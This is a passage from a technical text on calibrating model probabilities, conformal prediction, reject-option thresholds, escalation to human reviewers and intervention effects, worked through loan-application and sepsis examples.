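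Analysts correct probabilities with a *calibration set*, a group of completed cases that the model did not see in training. *Temperature scaling* divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, the temperature, chosen to fit the outcomes in this set. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a prediction of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, or 75%. A prediction of 60% becomes 55%. Because 50% always stays at 50%, the method can correct overconfidence but not probabilities that are all too low. *Platt scaling* can correct both, because it also shifts the log-odds up or down.

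*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the calibration cases by score, merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequencies never fall as the score rises, and uses each group's frequency as the new probability.

The healthcare study compared several of these repairs on the records of 995 sepsis patients at a Dutch hospital, about 10% of whom went to intensive care. In each of 200 rounds, the researchers trained a CatBoost model on a random resample of the patients, used 171 of the remaining patients for calibration and tested on the rest. Isotonic regression had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.032, but its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 0.419, against 0.198 for Platt scaling. The small calibration set is a likely cause. It contained only about 17 intensive-care patients, so isotonic regression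 could easily form a group of patients who all had the same outcome and assign that group a probability of 0% or 100%. A single exception in the test data would then add a very large penalty to the log loss.

The largest gap in any one bin averaged 47 percentage points even for isotonic regression, the best method on this measure. With roughly 200 test patients per round, some bins probably contained only a handful, so much of that gap may be noise. None of the repairs significantly improved the model's ranking of patients, which is expected because they only relabel its scores.

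The underlying model's listed inputs are another reason for caution. They include the total time from registration to discharge and an indicator for antibiotics followed by a transfer to intensive care. Nobody knows either of these while the decision is still open, and the second reveals the outcome. If the model used them as described, it would be less accurate in a running case.

### Calibration within groups of cases

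A model can be well calibrated overall even when its predictions are wrong for particular groups, because the errors can cancel out. Suppose it gives each of 200 loan applications a 70% chance of ending without a signature, and half are for cars and half for home improvements. If 50 of the car applications and 90 of the home improvement applications end that way, the total is 140 out of 200, exactly as predicted. But the prediction was too high for cars, where the rate was 50%, and too low for home improvements, where it was 90%. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it changes every 70% prediction in the same way.

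*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group on a list. The groups may overlap, as with car loans, loans above €20,000 and customers who have already had a call. The usual algorithm looks for a group and a prediction level where the outcomes differ from the prediction by more than a set tolerance. It shifts those predictions by the gap and searches again. The search must eventually end because each correction reduces the Brier score on the calibration data by the share of cases affected times the squared gap. In the example, correcting the car loans affects half the applications and closes a gap of 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.02.

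The bank has to identify the relevant groups first, and each group needs enough cases. For the dozen loans with an unusual purpose, a prediction of 70% would be compatible with anything from 6 to 11 failures, so the algorithm would have little basis for correcting it. The healthcare study reported calibration only for all patients together, so errors in different groups could have cancelled out in its results too.

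### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* leaves the model's forecast alone and puts a margin around it. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s. The usual form, split conformal prediction, works with any model. For the remaining time of a loan application, the steps are:

1. Train the model on some of the completed cases.
2. Use it to forecast the remaining time in m other completed cases, and record the size of each error.
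3. Sort the errors. For a target of 1 − α, take the error in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest.
4. Put this error on both sides of each new forecast. If it is 5 days, a forecast of 12 days becomes an interval of 7 to 17 days.

The proof ranks the new case's error among the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The interval contains the truth when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest old one, which means that it takes one of the lowest 90 places. The chance of that is 90%. The share of intervals that contain the truth is called the *coverage*.

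The argument holds for a model of any quality. A poor model has larger errors and therefore wider intervals, but its coverage is still 90%. Bellotti and Zhao conclude that conformal methods should be compared by the size of their intervals or sets. They also summarise an experiment in estimating a child's bone age from X-ray images. The coverage of the conformal intervals was close to the target at every confidence level, while that of a competing neural-network method was far from it. On a second data set, both methods fell slightly short of the target.

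A small calibration set may not give a useful interval. With eight cases and a 90% target, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. A 90% target needs at least 9 cases and a 95% target at least 19. Even with enough cases, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2025) point out in *Integrating permutation feature importance with conformal prediction for robust Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that coverage varies from set to set according to a Beta distribution. With 99 cases, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so a bank could easily end up with long-run coverage of 87%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

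This basic version gives every case the same margin, so an application that needs only a final signature and one with half its documents missing both get 5 days either way. A common remedy is to divide each calibration error by an estimate of how difficult the case is, such as the spread of its Monte Carlo dropout runs. If the 90th smallest of these ratios is 1.8, the margin for a new case is 1.8 times the standard deviation of its runs. A standard deviation of 2 days gives a margin of 3.6 days, and 6 days gives 10.8. If dropout gives spreads that are too small by the same factor for every case, the ratio corrects for it. A similar correction could help the sampling method of Mustroph and colleagues, whose loan forecasts were too often shorter than the true remaining time.

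Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2024), in *Augmenting post-hoc explanations for predictive process monitoring with uncertainty quantification*, combined Monte Carlo dropout with conformal prediction and called the result "conformalized Monte Carlo dropout". They evaluated it in manufacturing and added the resulting intervals to plots that show how a forecast changes with one input. They report that this helped to refine strategic and operational decisions. Conformal prediction provides good coverage with any model, so good coverage here would not be evidence in favour of dropout. Dropout is worth its computing time only if it makes the intervals narrower or makes their widths better match the difficulty of the cases.

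### What coverage leaves out

For an outcome, the method gives a set of labels instead of an interval. Suppose a model predicts whether the bank will accept or decline an application after checking it. Each calibration case's error is 1 minus the probability the model gave the true label. If these errors give a threshold of 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. An application with an 85% chance of acceptance gets the set {accept}, one with 20% gets {decline}, and one with 60% gets both labels. If the threshold is below 0.5, some sets can be empty. A gate could act on single-label sets and escalate everything else.

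Temperature scaling cannot change these sets, because it keeps the errors in the same order. Recalibration and conformal prediction therefore solve different problems, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

In the long run, 95% of sets at the 95% level contain the truth, but the rate for a particular kind of patient may be quite different. Bellotti and Zhao therefore claim too much when they write that a patient whose set contains diseases B and D has B or D with 95% probability. For a gate, the rate among single-label sets matters most. An invented example of 1,000 loan applications shows how far that rate can differ from the overall coverage.

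| Conformal set | Cases | Cases where the set contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 400 | 400 |
| One label | 600 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

Coverage is 90%, as intended. But a set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all 100 misses are among the cases on which the system would act, and its decisions are right only 83.3% of the time. In general, if a share s of the sets have one label, the error rate among them can be as high as α / s. At 90% coverage, if only a fifth of the sets have one label, half of the automatic decisions could be wrong. Raising the coverage target reduces the misses but also turns more single-label sets into two-label sets, so the new target alone does not determine the error rate among the remaining automatic decisions.

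In the sepsis data, this difference was small. The sets reached coverage of about 96% against a target of 95%, and roughly 90% of them had one label. The errors were concentrated among the sickest patients. For the model without recalibration, patients who went to intensive care were a tenth of all patients but about 95% of those whose sets missed the true label. By these figures, coverage was around 63% for intensive-care patients and close to 100% for everyone else. The study's reported "average coverage gap" of 18.7 percentage points fits this estimate if it averages the gaps of the two groups.

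Recalibration changed this somewhat. Among intensive-care patients who got a single-label set, that label was correct for 36% after Platt scaling and 55% after isotonic regression. A hospital that acted on every single-label set would have wrongly cleared about half of these patients or more, even though overall coverage stayed above target throughout.

The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction. The groups can be loan purposes, stages of the process or the outcomes themselves. This would also suit the German manufacturer's forecasts, whose intervals Mehdiyev and colleagues found least reliable in the low-uncertainty group. Separate calibration would widen those intervals until they covered 90% of the steps. But it needs data in every group. With 17 intensive-care patients for calibration and a 95% target, the threshold would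 be the 18th smallest of 17 errors, which does not exist. The label "intensive care" would then have to appear in every set, and the system could never clear a patient by itself. That is arguably the right result when there is so little data on the patients who matter most.

Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *ConformaDecompose*, look at the opposite problem, in which an ordinary case gets a wide interval because of large errors in unrelated cases. Their method groups the calibration cases, gradually reduces the weight of those unlike the current one, and records how far the interval shrinks. If a margin of 5 days falls to 2, 60% of it came from mixing different kinds of cases. If it barely moves, the cause is more likely to be noise or the limits of the model. They applied the method to estimates of car resale values. A bank could use it to find out where separate calibration is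 worthwhile, but should not let a gate act on the narrower interval, because the procedure keeps only steps that narrow the interval and the researchers claim no coverage guarantee for the result.

### Controlling the errors of automatic decisions

A more direct approach is to choose the gate's threshold by the error rate of the decisions it lets through. Suppose a bank considers letting the system act whenever its confidence is at least 90%. On 1,000 completed cases not used in training, the system would have acted on 600 and been wrong in 18, an error rate of 3%. The true rate could be higher, since chance affects which cases are in the sample, but a standard binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.4%, at 95% confidence. If the bank tolerates errors in 5% of automatic decisions, it can accept this threshold.

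By the same calculation, the bank needs at least 59 automatic decisions to support a limit of 5%, and 299 to support a limit of 1%, even if none of them are wrong. If the bank tries twenty thresholds and keeps the most convenient one that passes, that threshold may have passed only by chance. The bank can avoid this by deciding the order of the tests in advance, starting with a strict threshold, relaxing it step by step, and stopping at the first failure.

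*Conformal risk control* extends the counting argument behind coverage to other kinds of loss, provided that the loss for each case never rises as the gate gets stricter. A loss of 1 when the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, meets this condition. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 2%, the bank relaxes the gate as far as it can while keeping the number of wrong automatic decisions, plus one, at or below 20 (2% of 1,000), which allows 19 errors. The loss can also be an amount of money, as long as it has a known maximum.

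This limit applies to all cases, including those the system escalates. If the system acted on only 300 of the 999, 19 errors would be 6.3% of its decisions. The basic method can't control the error rate among those decisions, because a stricter gate doesn't always lower it. Sometimes the extra cases it escalates are mostly ones the system would have got right.

A third method suits banks that decide on applications in batches. It uses the conformal p-value, which *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a measure of how unusual a new observation is compared with past ones. To find applications it can safely accept automatically, the bank compares each new one with applications it declined in the past. If 2 of 199 declined applications had an acceptance score at least as high as the new application's, the p-value is (2 + 1) / 200 = 0.015. A low p-value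 means the application looks unlike those the bank has declined.

The bank then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, a standard procedure for running many tests at once. With 100 applications and a limit of 5%, it finds the largest number k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 100, and accepts the k applications with the smallest p-values. The bank would accept an application with a p-value of 0.015 if at least 30 of the 100 had p-values of 0.015 or lower. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted applications should be ones the bank would have declined.

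### Prefixes, shared staff and exchangeability

All the conformal guarantees depend on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the data would not change their probability. This is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent and come from the same distribution. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* describes exchangeability as a statistical version of a stable process that is under control.

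Mehdiyev and colleagues designed an experiment to find out which inputs matter for the intervals around production-time forecasts, but it also helps show what goes wrong when the calibration and test data differ. They shuffle one input at a time, for instance by giving each order the sheet width of another. If they shuffle an important input only in the test data, the forecasts get worse while the margin stays the same, so coverage should fall. If they shuffle it only in the calibration data, the margin grows and the intervals are wider than necessary. If they shuffle it in both, the two sets are alike again, and coverage should return to its target with wider intervals. The guarantee can therefore hold with bad data as long as they are equally bad in both sets, which is not the case when a scanner breaks after calibration.

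Exchangeability is a more basic problem for running cases, because each case supplies many prefixes. The 2017 loan log has about 38 events per application, so 99 prefixes could come from as few as three applications. If one customer goes on holiday, the forecasts for many of her prefixes will be wrong for the same reason. The 99 errors then contain far less information than 99 errors from separate cases. The problem is worse if some prefixes of a case are in the training data and others are in the calibration set, because the model was trained on that case's outcome. The calibration errors will then be too small, and the intervals for new customers will be too narrow.

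The remedy is to calibrate by case, keeping all prefixes of an application in the same part of the data. The bank can then draw one prefix at random from each calibration case, or calibrate separately for each stage, such as ten days after the offer. If it wants a guarantee for the whole case, it can record the largest error across all the prefixes of each calibration case and use the 90th smallest of 99 such errors to set the interval width. For 90% of new applications, every interval should then contain the truth. These intervals are wider, but they suit a gate that checks the case after every event, since each check is another chance to act on a wrong prediction.

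Cases also affect each other when they compete for the same staff. If two loan officers fall ill, every application in that week runs late. Annual coverage of 90% could consist of 45 weeks at 98% and 7 weeks at 40%, so the errors would cluster in the weeks when employees have the least time to correct them. Adding the current workload to the model's inputs can help, and so can calibrating separately for busy and quiet periods. To estimate accurately how much coverage varies, the bank should hold out entire weeks instead of individual cases.

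The choice of completed cases can also introduce bias. Among applications submitted last month, the ones already complete are the quick ones. If the bank calibrates on them, it will underestimate how long the others take. It should select cases by their start date and wait until nearly all of them have finished. Bellotti and Zhao mention a related problem in credit scoring, where a lender builds a model on older, mostly male cardholders and then applies it to younger applicants, more of whom are women. Changes in the process over time can also break exchangeability.

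The sepsis study avoided most of these problems because it had one row of data per patient and drew calibration and test patients at random from the same 18 months. Its coverage of 96% confirms that the method works when exchangeability holds, but is weak evidence that it would work in a hospital that calibrates on last year's patients and predicts for this year's. Bellotti and Zhao recommend measuring coverage in any case, because programming errors can also invalidate the guarantee. The most informative test for a bank would calibrate on complete earlier cases, predict for later ones, and report the weekly coverage and the weekly error rate of the automatic decisions.

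## How confident must a system be before it acts?

Even a well-calibrated model will get about one in five decisions wrong when it is 80% confident. Whether a bank can accept that error rate depends on the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of having an employee check each decision. The bank can use these two costs to calculate how confident the system must be before it acts without a check.

### The threshold from two costs

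Suppose the system is about to accept or decline a loan application, and its decision is right with probability p. If it acts, a right decision costs nothing and a wrong one costs c_error. If it escalates, the bank pays c_review for an employee's time, and the employee (for now) always gets it right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_error, so it is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 − c_review / c_error.

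If an error costs €400 and a review costs €100, the system should act when its confidence is above 75%. At 90% confidence, acting costs €40 on average, which is less than a review. At 60%, it costs €160. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. When there are only two possible decisions, the likelier one is right at least half the time. The system should therefore decide every application itself if a review costs more than half as much as an error.

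Under *Chow's rule*, a machine refuses to answer whenever its most likely answer has a probability below a set threshold. The rule goes back to early machines for reading characters. Chow (1957) let such a machine refuse to name a character, assigned weights to errors, refusals and correct readings, and looked for the design with the lowest average loss. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the error rate to the refusal rate. Researchers now call such refusal a *reject option* or *selective prediction*. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats Chow's rule as optimal.

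Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only whether a case falls above or below the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. At a threshold of 0.75, confusing 88% with 96% doesn't change the decision. If an error cost €1,000, the threshold would be 0.9, and the same confusion would change it.

*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses the same rule to assess how language models escalate, and states two theorems about it. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, 1 − c_review / c_error is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. If the system adds a constant error μ to every probability, it in effect lowers the threshold by μ, and expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction.

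Both proofs take a few lines. A lower threshold lets the system act on cases where the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review, and a higher one sends cases to review where the expected cost is less. The theorems also assume that some cases fall near the threshold. If no application has a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, every threshold in that range leads to the same decisions, so the bank can use any of them.

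### Reviewers who make mistakes

Employees also misjudge applications. If they err at rate h, escalating costs c_review + h × c_error, and the system should act when

p > 1 − h − c_review / c_error.

With h = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. At 70% confidence, acting now costs €120 on average and escalating costs €140.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a single-author preprint, arrives at the same formula for a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger one. In Shaikh's simulation, the stronger model has a 90% chance of being right on every task, however hard. The best policy escalated 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 90% for the stronger model alone. Shaikh warns against giving that gain any weight, because it comes from the assumption that difficulty doesn't affect the stronger model.

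A bank has to watch for the same problem, because the h in the formula is the error rate on the cases that reach the reviewer, which are often the hard ones. Suppose employees err on 10% of all applications but on 25% of those the gate escalates. The threshold is then 0.5, so review is never worthwhile when the choice is between accepting and declining.

A case that is hard for the model isn't necessarily hard for a person. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) found that human experts were less likely to err than the algorithm in some cases and more likely in others, and that it was partly possible to predict which. It therefore makes sense for the bank to estimate h separately for different kinds of application, as far as it has evidence on how accurate its reviewers are.

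### Different costs for accepting and declining

So far, every wrong decision has cost €400. In lending, accepting a customer who defaults usually costs more than turning away one who would have repaid. Suppose the first mistake costs €2,000 and the second €400, and a review costs €100 and is always right. The table shows the expected cost of each action.

| Chance that the customer would repay | Accept | Decline | Review | Cheapest |
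|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | €60 | €388 | €100 | Accept |
| 80% | €400 | €320 | €100 | Review |
| 20% | €1,600 | €80 | €100 | Decline |

The system should accept above 95%, decline below 25% and escalate everything in between. This means it needs 95% confidence to accept but only 75% to decline. If no reviewer were available, it should decline the customer in the middle row, even though she would probably repay. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the similar example of a bank that may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment even if it is most likely legitimate. He recommends training the model on the data as they are, then using its probabilities to find the action with the lowest expected cost. He argues that the common alternative at the time, changing the mix of good and bad cases in the training data, has little effect on standard methods.

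Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known set of German loan data came with a table that set the cost at 5 for accepting a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing one who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. He calls this incoherent, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer was. The mistake doesn't change the choice between accepting and refusing, which depends only on the difference between the two costs for each type of customer. That difference is the same if the bank instead counts every refusal as 0 and the profit on a good loan as a gain of 1.

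When review is an option, the bank needs to measure its value from the same baseline as accepting or refusing. Suppose a good loan earns €400, a default loses €2,000 and a refusal earns nothing. Accepting the customer with an 80% chance of repaying loses €80 on average. Review costs €100 but leads to a profitable loan 80% of the time, for an average gain of €220. A bank that counts review only as a €100 cost would decline her automatically and miss that gain.

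Costs can also depend on the amount of money involved. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the payment, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. By these figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least 85% sure that the payment is legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is more than 96% sure.

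### The price of overconfidence

In the earlier simple case, where any error costs €400 and a perfect review costs €100, suppose the model overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points. When its stated confidence is 75%, the true probability is 65%, so acting has an expected cost of €140, which is €40 more than a review. The system will wrongly skip review for applications with true probabilities from 65% to 75%. If these are evenly spread, the bank loses an average of about €20 on each.

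If the true probabilities of all applications were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a fifth of them would fall in that range, and the overconfidence would cost an average of €4 per application. An overstatement of 0.2 would let through twice as many and lose twice as much on each, raising the average cost to €16. Large errors in confidence are therefore disproportionately expensive. Underconfidence also costs money through unnecessary reviews, and it can be the more expensive mistake if most applications lie just above the threshold.

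Shaikh proves that, at the cost-based threshold, this loss is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the stated and true probabilities. Here that limit is €40 per application, ten times the actual loss of €4, because most errors in the probability don't change the decision. The limit doesn't hold at other thresholds. Shaikh withdrew an earlier claim that it did after finding a counterexample in which a tiny error in the probability changed a decision with a lot at stake.

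Nobody can observe the true probability, so Shaikh recommends judging the model by its Brier score. This works because the gap between that score and the best achievable one also limits how large the loss can be. A low expected calibration error isn't enough, because a model that gives every application the base rate has an error of zero without distinguishing between applications at all.

Shaikh also simulated models that are confidently wrong by giving some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. But recalibration only relabels the scores, so detecting the failures that look like successes would take better information about each task.

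*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity*, where the outcome is hard to predict from the inputs, from *novelty*, where the case is far from the training data, such as a loan unlike any in the log. The confidence of most standard classifiers reflects only ambiguity. To catch novel cases before they reach the model, a bank can add a separate filter without retraining anything. Such a filter rarely helps with ambiguous cases, because it doesn't use the model's prediction.

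One threshold may not be enough if a model's confidence is less accurate for some classes than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A bank whose model is overconfident only when it accepts could raise only the threshold for accepting. It could also try many thresholds on completed cases and keep the one with the lowest cost, an approach Elkan suggests for models that rank cases well but give extreme probabilities. scikit-learn, a widely used software library, includes a tool for this and demonstrates it on the German loan data.

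### More cases than reviewers can take

A threshold of 0.75 might send 300 applications a day to a team that can handle 100. The bank then has to choose among them, and the least confident cases aren't always the best choice. For each application, the expected saving from review is

(1 − p − h) × c_error − c_review.

The bank ranks the applications by this figure and escalates them to staff, starting with the highest, until the staff have no time for more or the saving reaches zero. In the invented example below, a review costs €100.

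| Application | Chance the system is right | Cost of an error | Reviewer's error rate | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large business loan | 90% | €4,000 | 5% | €100 |
| Ordinary car loan | 60% | €400 | 10% | €20 |
| Loan with contradictory documents | 55% | €400 | 40% | −€80 |

If there is time for only one review, the bank should review the business loan, even though the system is most confident about it. The loan with contradictory documents isn't worth reviewing, because the employee would do hardly better than the system. If some reviews take longer than others, the bank should rank them by the reduction in error costs per minute of review, leaving out the cost of staff time.

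Applications also arrive throughout the day, so nobody can rank them all in the morning. A workable approximation is to use the cut-off from previous days and raise it when the queue grows.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) extends this kind of allocation to a team. Its method trains a model to predict how likely people are to err on a given case, then assigns cases to minimize the total cost of errors within each person's capacity. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine analysts, the method reduced the cost of misclassification by 8.4% on average. Because the analysts were synthetic, the tests show that the allocation works when human errors follow a pattern the model can learn, but not whether real analysts' errors follow such a pattern.

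Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets their accuracy vary with the number of cases they have already handled, and keeps the share of escalated cases between a lower and an upper limit. Escalating a case late in the day may therefore help less than escalating it in the morning. The model's workload count never goes down, so it doesn't account for reviewers recovering during quiet hours.

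### Error against automation rate

A bank can compare the results of different thresholds before choosing one. Suppose the system is well calibrated and assesses 1,000 applications: 400 with 98% confidence, 300 with 90%, 200 with 70% and 100 with 55%. The table shows the results as the bank sends more groups to human reviewers, starting with the least confident. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, each review costs €100 and each error costs €400.

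| Automation rate | Reviews | Wrong automatic decisions | Error rate of automatic decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 143 | 14.3% | €57,200 |
| 90% | 100 | 98 | 10.9% | €49,200 |
| 70% | 300 | 38 | 5.4% | €45,200 |
| 40% | 600 | 8 | 2.0% | €63,200 |

Cost is lowest at 70% automation, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.75. In the table, the first 100 reviews prevent 0.45 errors each, the next 200 prevent 0.30 each, and the following 300 only 0.10 each. A review costs €100 and an error €400, so a review is worth its cost if it prevents at least 0.25 errors. This is Chow's relation between errors and refusals, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) summarises as a curve whose slope equals the cost ratio, with diminishing returns as the machine refuses more cases. If the bank had staff for only 100 reviews, another 200 would cost €20,000 and save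 €24,000 in errors.

A bank that can't put a price on errors can limit the error rate of automatic decisions and automate as many decisions as that limit allows. It can also fix the share of decisions it automates and minimize the error rate. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this second approach when the bottleneck is how fast people can process escalated cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that when the true probabilities are known, all these approaches lead to the same kind of gate, which lets a case through if the expected loss from acting is below a threshold. The only refinement is that if many cases lie exactly on the threshold, the gate may have to let a random share of them through to meet the target.

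Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it. Franc and colleagues show that this area equals the expected error rate if someone picked the automation rate at random, with every rate equally likely. A bank would choose its rate deliberately, so when the curves of two systems cross, it should compare them at the rate it needs. The system with the better area may be worse at that rate. Hendrickx and colleagues add that the test data must include the kinds of case the gate is meant to catch. If the data contain no unusual loans, the curve can't show how the gate handles them.

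### Training the model and the gate together

All these gates work with a finished model. *Learning to defer* trains the model and the escalation rule together, taking into account how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose a small model can't learn both car loans and business loans accurately, and employees are good at business loans. Joint training can let the model concentrate on car loans and leave business loans to the employees. If the model were trained separately, it would use some of its capacity on business loans it would never decide. In the seminar report by De Giacomo and colleagues, the working group on uncertainty names this approach as a possible way to decide when a process system should return control to a person.

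Franc and colleagues prove that when the true probabilities are known, the same predictions are optimal whether or not the system can refuse to decide. This suggests that joint training helps because real models have limited capacity and data, so a large model trained on plenty of cases may gain little from it.

Joint training also has practical drawbacks. Hendrickx and colleagues note that it needs an algorithm designed for the particular model, takes more computation, and may require full retraining to change the escalation rate. If the probability and threshold are separate, a bank that loses two reviewers only has to recalculate the threshold. Shaikh prefers keeping them separate for this reason, and because employees can read and check a stated probability.

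Getting suitable training data is another obstacle. According to Alves and colleagues, earlier methods need a human decision on every training case in addition to the outcome, while theirs needs only one person's decision per case. Neither approach fills another gap in loan data. If the bank declined an application, it can't know whether the customer would have repaid, so it can't tell whether the employee was right.

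### Costs that are hard to state

The formula is reliable only if the costs in it are accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption of known, fixed costs as a limitation of their model, since both error and review costs may be uncertain in practice. Even the cost of a review is hard to estimate from an employee's hourly wage alone, because a review also makes customers wait longer but gives the bank an example from which the model can learn.

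A rough range for the cost of an error may be enough. If the bank knows only that an error costs between €200 and €1,000, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The system can act on every application above 0.9, whatever the exact cost, and the bank needs a better estimate only if many applications fall below that.

Some consequences, such as a doctor's lost minutes and a missed diagnosis, can't be measured in the same unit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets two limits on how much the classifier may refuse, instead of stating error costs. These limits still imply how bad an error is compared with a review. If the resulting rule sends every case below 95% confidence to a reviewer, and reviewers are reliable, a bank using it treats one error as being as bad as paying for twenty reviews. Managers may find it easier to say whether they agree with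 that ratio than to come up with a cost themselves.

Rare large losses are a more serious problem, because they raise the average a lot and are easy to miss. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors cost €200 and the other costs €20,200. The average is €400, as before, and half of it comes from that single error. A bank that estimates the cost from 50 past errors has a 60% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones. It would then estimate the average at €200 and set the threshold at 0.5. With two possible decisions, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system would never escalate. Basing the cost of an error on the size of the loan helps if the large losses come from large loans.

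Averaging also gives one loss of €1 million the same weight as a thousand losses of €1,000, although only the first might ruin a small lender. Automatic decisions can also fail together, since a single faulty input could make the system wrong on hundreds of applications in one morning, with 95% confidence in each decision.

Elkan notes that losses can be measured in wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as in money, but the calculation still needs them on one scale. For some harms, people disagree about where on that scale they belong. They disagree, for example, about how many reviews are justified to avoid turning down a customer because of her ethnicity, and the bank bears only part of that harm. If the bank counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too low for the people it wrongly declines. It can include harm to customers in the calculation, but for some decisions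 it is better to have a rule in the frame that forbids the system to act alone, however confident it is.

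## Does a confident prediction justify the intervention?

A decision to accept or decline a loan turns out right or wrong, so a bank can set a threshold on the chance that it is right. But even if the bank correctly predicts that a customer will turn down the loan, a follow-up call may not be worthwhile.

Suppose customer A declines a loan offer with probability 0.9 whether or not the bank calls, while customer B declines with probability 0.5 without a call and 0.3 with one. A call costs €10 and a signed loan earns €400. Calling 100 customers costs €1,000, which gains nothing if they are like A but brings in 20 more loans, worth €8,000, if they are like B. If the bank called only customers whose predicted chance of declining exceeds 70%, it would call A and not B. More accurate predictions wouldn't change this, because these probabilities are already exactly right.

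*Prescriptive Process Monitoring for Cost-Aware Cycle Time Reduction* (2021) also distinguishes cases that need an intervention from cases that would benefit from one, and notes that earlier methods looked for cases that need one. *Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, also from 2021, reviews 36 papers and recommends more tests in real organisations and policies that take causality into account.

### Two field experiments

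One such test had already taken place at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. Each month about 4% of its 300,000 recipients are overpaid, mostly because they misreported other income, and UWV has to reclaim the money. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (Dees, de Leoni and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on 73,153 past recipients to predict who was likely to be overpaid. The model worked fairly well. The 10% of recipients with the highest scores accounted for 19% of all overpayments. Employees then held brainstorming sessions to choose an intervention and settled on an email explaining the most common mistakes.

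From August to October 2017, UWV applied the system to 35,812 of 86,850 cases and emailed the customers in the 6,747 cases that scored above 0.8. Overpayments occurred in 3.8% of the cases handled with the system and 4.0% of the others. The difference was not significant, and Dees and colleagues conclude that the email was ineffective. One employee had expected it to work because customers hardly ever make mistakes after someone has talked them through the form.

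The result does not fully support that conclusion. Only 19% of the cases in the test group got an email, so any effect on them would look about five times smaller in the group's average. If the two groups were comparable and the cases independent, the reduction among those emailed was about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 2.5. The email may have had no effect, or it may have prevented perhaps a quarter of these customers' overpayments. Scoring the control group too, and comparing only high-risk customers, would have made the interval about half as wide.

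*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed a larger experiment, in which the intervention did work. In 2017, the City University of New York sent reminders to renew financial aid applications to a random half of 25,167 students. The reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. If the university could have reminded only half of the students, choosing them at random would have kept 50% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Choosing those with the largest estimated effects would have kept 68%, and the best rule, which gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying, would have kept around 75%. Giving priority to the students least likely to apply would have done very poorly, although they seemed to need the reminder most.

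### What an intervention effect is

The standard definition uses two *potential outcomes* for each case. Y(1) is the outcome if the bank calls and Y(0) the outcome if it doesn't, with 1 for a signed loan and 0 otherwise. For cases with recorded characteristics x, the *intervention effect* is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the average difference the call makes among customers who look like this one in the log. It is 0 for customer A and 0.2 for customer B.

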